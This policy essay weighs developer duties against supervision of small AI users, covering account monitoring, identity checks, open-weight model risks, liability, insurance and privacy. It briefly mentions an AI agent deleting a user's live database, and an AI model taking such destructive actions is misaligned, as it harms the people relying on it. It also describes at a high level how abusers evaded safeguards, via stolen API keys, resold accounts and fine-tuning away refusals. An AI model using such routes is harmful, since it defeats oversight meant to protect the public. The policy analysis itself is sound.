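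AI use by firms is also hard to measure consistently. The Census Bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services" until November 2025, when it began asking about any business function. Reported use jumped, so the older and newer figures aren't comparable. On October 19, 2026, because of a presidential order, it changed the wording again to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", explaining that this used to be called AI. Some owners who use a chatbot for emails may not think of it as superintelligence. Willison hopes the new wording won't confuse firms but calls its effect on the results an open question.

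Safety regulators are used to working with older information. OSHA's low-hazard list uses injury rates from two years earlier, which is reasonable for businesses like bookstores. A comparable list of low-risk AI uses would be based on the models of 2024, which predate agents that could run an extortion campaign. The ten-employee limit for small farms has stayed the same for fifty years, and the people who chose it would still recognize the main hazards on those farms. Legislators who set a limit for AI users today can't expect the hazards to remain as familiar.

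## Can duties on AI developers replace supervision of small users?

No inspector sees a landlord paste rental applications into a chatbot, but the request passes through the developer's computers. Developers can therefore observe small users in a way that OSHA has never been able to observe small farms. They can also block a request, close an account or change the model for everyone at once. These powers work much better against a hacker than against the landlord, and developers lose most of them once a user downloads an open-weight model.

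### Safeguards and account monitoring

A developer that hosts a model can apply several layers of control to every user, whether a teenager at home or a bank. It trains the model to refuse some requests, such as requests for instructions to make a nerve agent. Separate programs called classifiers check users' messages and the model's answers, and can block either. The developer's investigators look for patterns across many conversations and close the accounts of people who break the rules.

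Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 and received 35,000 appeals (Anthropic 2025). Those accounts probably belonged to far fewer people, because one fraudulent operation can open thousands.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Two thirds of the accounts had used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware. The least skilled hackers used about 16 attack techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so a beginner with AI can now attempt most of what an expert does. Account monitoring suits this threat because it works regardless of the user's size or skill.

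Relying on developers to supervise small users has clear limits. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking activist who used Claude to attack European political parties, media and think tanks, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The activist worked for a month with stolen API keys, so the attacks were mixed in with the ordinary activity of paying customers. An API key is a password that lets a program use a model at the key owner's expense.

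In another case, a studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps on which about three quarters of the profiles were AI characters posing as people. Over two weeks in April 2026, these characters talked to at least 25,000 users, who paid to keep the conversations going. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, so a classifier that checks one conversation at a time would have found no fraud, and investigators had to notice how the accounts were connected.

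Some requests are ambiguous even to experts. Researchers used Claude to redesign toxins, work that can lead to painkillers or weapons. Anthropic's classifiers let most of it through because they are meant to stop novices from making known weapons. Anthropic concluded that filters can't reliably judge a user's purpose in such fields, and that only vetted users should get its most advanced biological capabilities.

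A developer also sees only the part of an operation that uses its model. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes a Russian influence campaign in Latin America that ran a fake research center. Much of the center's published work was original research by local employees who apparently didn't know whom they worked for (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). OpenAI could close the campaign's accounts, but it couldn't close the center.

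Misuse reports contain only the cases that developers caught and chose to publish, so they don't show how many others went unnoticed. They also mostly cover deliberate wrongdoing. A landlord who asks a chatbot to rank applicants is making an ordinary request, and nothing in the conversation would alert an investigator.

### Identity checks and terms of use

A banned user can open another account unless the developer knows who they are. In April 2026 Anthropic was introducing identity checks for "a few use cases", according to a copy of its help page in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* (2026). In 2025 OpenAI began requiring a government ID from organizations that wanted to build software on some of its most advanced models.

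Cloud providers, which rent out computers, could run similar checks on people who operate models themselves. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, much as banks do, and report those who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal did not cover American customers. Its reporting duty covered only training, so it would not have applied to someone who rents a server to run an existing model.

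Identity checks make bans harder to evade and deter people who are afraid of being traced. They work less well when someone resells access. Anthropic found that one account was passing on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of those customers had used Claude to draft a grant application for research on live orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. At best, an identity check on that account would have identified the reseller.

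Customers accept an AI developer's terms of use when they open an account. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 forbids automating high-stakes decisions about housing or employment without human review. This gives a landlord with three apartments a contractual duty to review such decisions, even in states without an AI law. But the contract is with OpenAI, so a rejected applicant generally can't enforce it. OpenAI also can't see whether the landlord thought about the AI's ranking of applicants or just copied it.

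Developers lose money when they enforce their terms. Customers who broke Anthropic's rules brought in an estimated 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). Some of these customers may not have been dangerous, since a company can break the rules just by using Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Voluntary enforcement costs the strictest developer the most, which is a good argument for requiring the same effort from all developers.

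### What developers tell deployers

A ten-person firm can't test a hiring tool on thousands of applicants, so it depends on the developer to explain the tool's weaknesses. The EU will require the instructions for high-risk systems to cover accuracy and known risks, which will help small firms that buy specialized software and read the instructions. Developers of general-purpose models must provide documentation mainly to companies that build products on those models, so a bakery that uses an ordinary chatbot gets much less information.

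A small business might take on the developer's duties by accident. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) explains that the AI Act gives providers the most duties partly because companies further upstream may be better able to reduce harm. But another company can become the provider, for instance by changing the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it counts as high-risk. A bakery that used a chatbot to screen job applicants would arguably do this. The paper cites estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some systems. A bakery is unlikely to pay that much, and most would never learn that the rule exists.

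Security advice often assumes an organization with several people. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Britain's NCSC advises organizations to decide, before connecting an AI agent to real data, who owns the agent, approves its access, monitors it, reviews incidents and can stop it. In a one-person business, the owner does all five jobs, with nobody else to catch mistakes.

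### Open-weight models and the Kimi test

Account monitoring works only if users send their requests to the developer. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer sees no requests and has no account to close. The developer also can't recall the files or force the user to install an update. Users can remove a model's refusals by training it a little further. They can also run it on computers without an internet connection, as the news site Forkast points out.

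The developer therefore has to make an open-weight model safe before releasing it. Moonshot, a Chinese company, tried to do this in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training. During that training, the model became steadily better at hacking. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks among the practice exercises. The company removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

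*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports how Moonshot measured the effect of the claimed reduction. The company tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model got the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose.

| Model | Hacking tasks solved |
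|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The extra training would have raised K3's score by 57 points, and removing the data reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The released model fails twice as often as the unfiltered one but still succeeds four times out of five, so the removal would barely hinder an attacker with many possible targets.

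Attackers can also choose another model. Moonshot's cut lowered the best open-model score in the table by only about 5 points, from 90.5 percent to 85.7, because DeepSeek's model was still available. Cutting Moonshot's score to zero would not have lowered the best score any further. A duty to remove dangerous skills from open-weight models would therefore have to apply to every leading developer, including those in other countries.

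Moonshot said it didn't want open-weight models to extend the limits of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that defenders need such models to check old code for flaws. These are reasonable points, but developers of closed models can ban an attacker, while Moonshot can't ban someone who runs K3.1 Pro privately, so a slightly weaker open model may still be more dangerous.

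The UK's AI Security Institute has estimated that open models are four to seven months behind closed ones, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The institute warned that open models' growing hacking ability creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". If the estimate is right, an ability that developers of closed models monitor today could be available without monitoring in about half a year.

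Removing data may work better when the danger lies in specialized knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered material related to biological weapons out of the training data of small models. The models still lacked most of this knowledge even after considerable further training on such material. Hacking overlaps heavily with ordinary programming, so it is harder to remove from a model that companies want to use for writing software.

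A developer can also delay a release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai, another Chinese company, held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model because of cybersecurity risk. The delay gives software companies time to fix weaknesses, but it helps a ten-person firm only if the firm installs the fixes.

For now, the size of the largest open-weight models limits who can run them at home. The download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, and the weights of Kimi K3 take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in memory. A self-employed gardener would probably use such a model through a hosting company. Lawmakers could require these companies, which are far fewer than their users, to monitor accounts as closed developers do. But smaller open-weight models already run on laptops, and a determined attacker could choose a host in a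 country without such a rule.

Kimi K3's license does little to restrict private use. TechInformed reports that the license requires some businesses that sell access to the model to sign an agreement with Moonshot, and larger ones to display its brand. These conditions don't apply to anyone who uses the model internally.

### Laws that apply to small users anyway

Ordinary law still applies to someone who downloads a model. Fraud is a crime whether the model runs on a laptop or in a data center. Under negligence law, people must pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, regardless of how many employees they have.

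In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible after its website chatbot misinformed a passenger about a discount for bereaved travelers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A plumber whose chatbot misled a customer could expect the same ruling. But Moffatt received only about C$800, which would not have paid for a lawyer, so many people with a similar claim would give up.

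Discrimination laws often have size thresholds that exempt some of the smallest employers and landlords. Professional licensing applies to a lawyer who works alone as much as to one in a large firm, and losing a license is a serious threat even to someone with too few assets to pay a fine. But most landlords and employers don't need a license.

The revised EU Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 9, 2026, makes it easier to sue manufacturers. It treats software as a product, including AI that people use over the internet. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and a defect seems likely.

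The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, so it would help a patient injured by a faulty AI medical app. It wouldn't help a rejected tenant, because it doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss. Jason Lemkin couldn't have used it in Europe either, because the database an AI agent deleted was a business one. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, although a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for the defects.

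One provision lets a manufacturer that uses a small company's software agree not to seek reimbursement from that company after paying a claim. The agreement doesn't limit the victim's right to sue either company.

Deployers are still subject to ordinary national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive that would have made it easier to prove that a deployer's carelessness with AI had caused harm, but it decided to withdraw the proposal in 2025.

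### When a small user can't pay

Suppose a self-employed consultant gives an AI agent access to a client's customer records. The agent has a 1 percent chance each year of leaking them, which would do $2 million of harm. Limiting its access would cost $2,000 a year and halve the chance of a leak, preventing $10,000 of expected harm a year. But if the consultant owns only $100,000, a court can't take more than that, so the precaution reduces the consultant's own expected loss by only $500 a year.

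Let r be the reduction in the chance of harm, s the chance that the victims discover the cause and win, and W the owner's assets or the size of the harm, whichever is smaller. A precaution that costs c is worthwhile for the owner only if

s × r × W > c

The precaution is worth its cost to the consultant only if the consultant has more than $400,000 in assets when victims always win, or more than $1.6 million when they win one time in four. Liability therefore has the least effect on the poorest users and on harms that are hard to trace, such as an unfair ranking.

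Compulsory insurance could solve part of this problem, as it does for cars. If the consultant had to carry $2 million in coverage, the insurer would pay the victims and could require the consultant to limit the AI agent's access. But insurers would probably price AI use as crudely as they price small firms' workers' compensation, so a careful consultant might pay as much as a careless one.

Many older business insurance policies don't mention AI, so an insurer may treat a chatbot's mistake like an employee's or dispute the claim. Some insurers now exclude AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, wrote optional clauses for use from January 2026 that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, drafted a much broader exclusion for some professional and management liability policies.

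Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering losses from faulty chatbots through a company called Armilla, which first assesses how well the system works. Such an assessment is practical for a company that sells a chatbot to thousands of customers, but it would probably cost too much for a landlord with three apartments.

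Insurers can normally pay for a few losses out of many customers' premiums. That stops working if a flaw in one model causes thousands of claims in the same week. Insurers might therefore keep excluding AI from small firms' policies even if those firms are careful, unless developers or governments bear some of the risk of such a failure.

### Should developers carry all the duties?

Regulating only developers would save a lot of money, because millions of small firms would not each have to learn a new rule. Developers can also protect people who would never read a rule. After its agent deleted Lemkin's database, Replit began automatically separating customers' test databases from their live ones.

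A developer can't correct errors in a user's data without knowing the facts. If a landlord mixes up two applicants' records, even a perfectly fair chatbot will rank them wrongly. Only the landlord can check the original documents, call the applicant or reconsider the decision. Deployers also choose whether an AI agent may send emails or spend money without approval.

If developers had to pay for every harm, users would have less reason to be careful, and developers might refuse useful requests, such as a tenant's questions about a lease. Companies would also have more reason to argue that they aren't developers. Yew and colleagues suggest that some might add a token human reviewer so that their product arguably falls outside the AI Act's definition of an AI system.

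Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recognize in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that even perfectly designed safety policies can't prevent every serious harm. They recommend that governments collect reports of harm after a model's release and let existing regulators act on them. These reports could reveal a flaw that many small users share, but only if tenants or landlords notice something wrong, so reporting works best alongside a duty to tell applicants about the AI.

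Duties on developers can therefore replace most of what an inspector would do about dangerous abilities in hosted models. They can do much less about unfair decisions by small deployers, and they currently do little about either problem with the most capable open-weight models.

### The privacy cost

Monitoring by developers also takes away some of the privacy that household exemptions protect. A housing inspector sees a home only during a visit, but a developer's classifiers can check every conversation, including those about people's illnesses, debts and marriages.

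Most of the people such a system flags may be innocent. Suppose 100 of every million users are planning serious harm, and a classifier catches 99 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 99 dangerous users and about 10,000 harmless ones. Staff would have to read the private conversations of roughly 100 innocent people for each dangerous person they found.

Searches of a much smaller group also turn up mostly innocent activity. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of use linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

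Governments can also demand records that a company keeps. Anthropic says the requests it handles may include the content of conversations. For 2024 it reported between 0 and 99 national security demands, a range that doesn't show whether it received any. Private lawsuits can have similar effects. In 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, in a copyright case brought by newspapers.

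US federal law requires online companies to report the child sexual abuse images they find, but it doesn't require them to search for any. Many, including Anthropic, search voluntarily. If Congress required these searches, courts might treat the companies as government agents, and the constitutional limits on government searches would then apply. A law requiring AI developers to monitor all users for dangerous requests could face the same problem.

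Lawmakers could make monitoring less intrusive by requiring it only for a few catastrophic dangers, such as biological weapons, and by requiring companies to delete other records quickly. Monitoring for unfair treatment of tenants or employees would be far more intrusive, because a developer would have to examine ordinary business conversations and guess what the user did afterwards. A notice gives a rental applicant a chance to complain without anyone reading the landlord's other messages.

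Private use of open-weight models has benefits too. A doctor can run one on the clinic's own computer so that no outside company sees patients' details. But the same privacy lets an extortionist hide from the people who would otherwise close the account.
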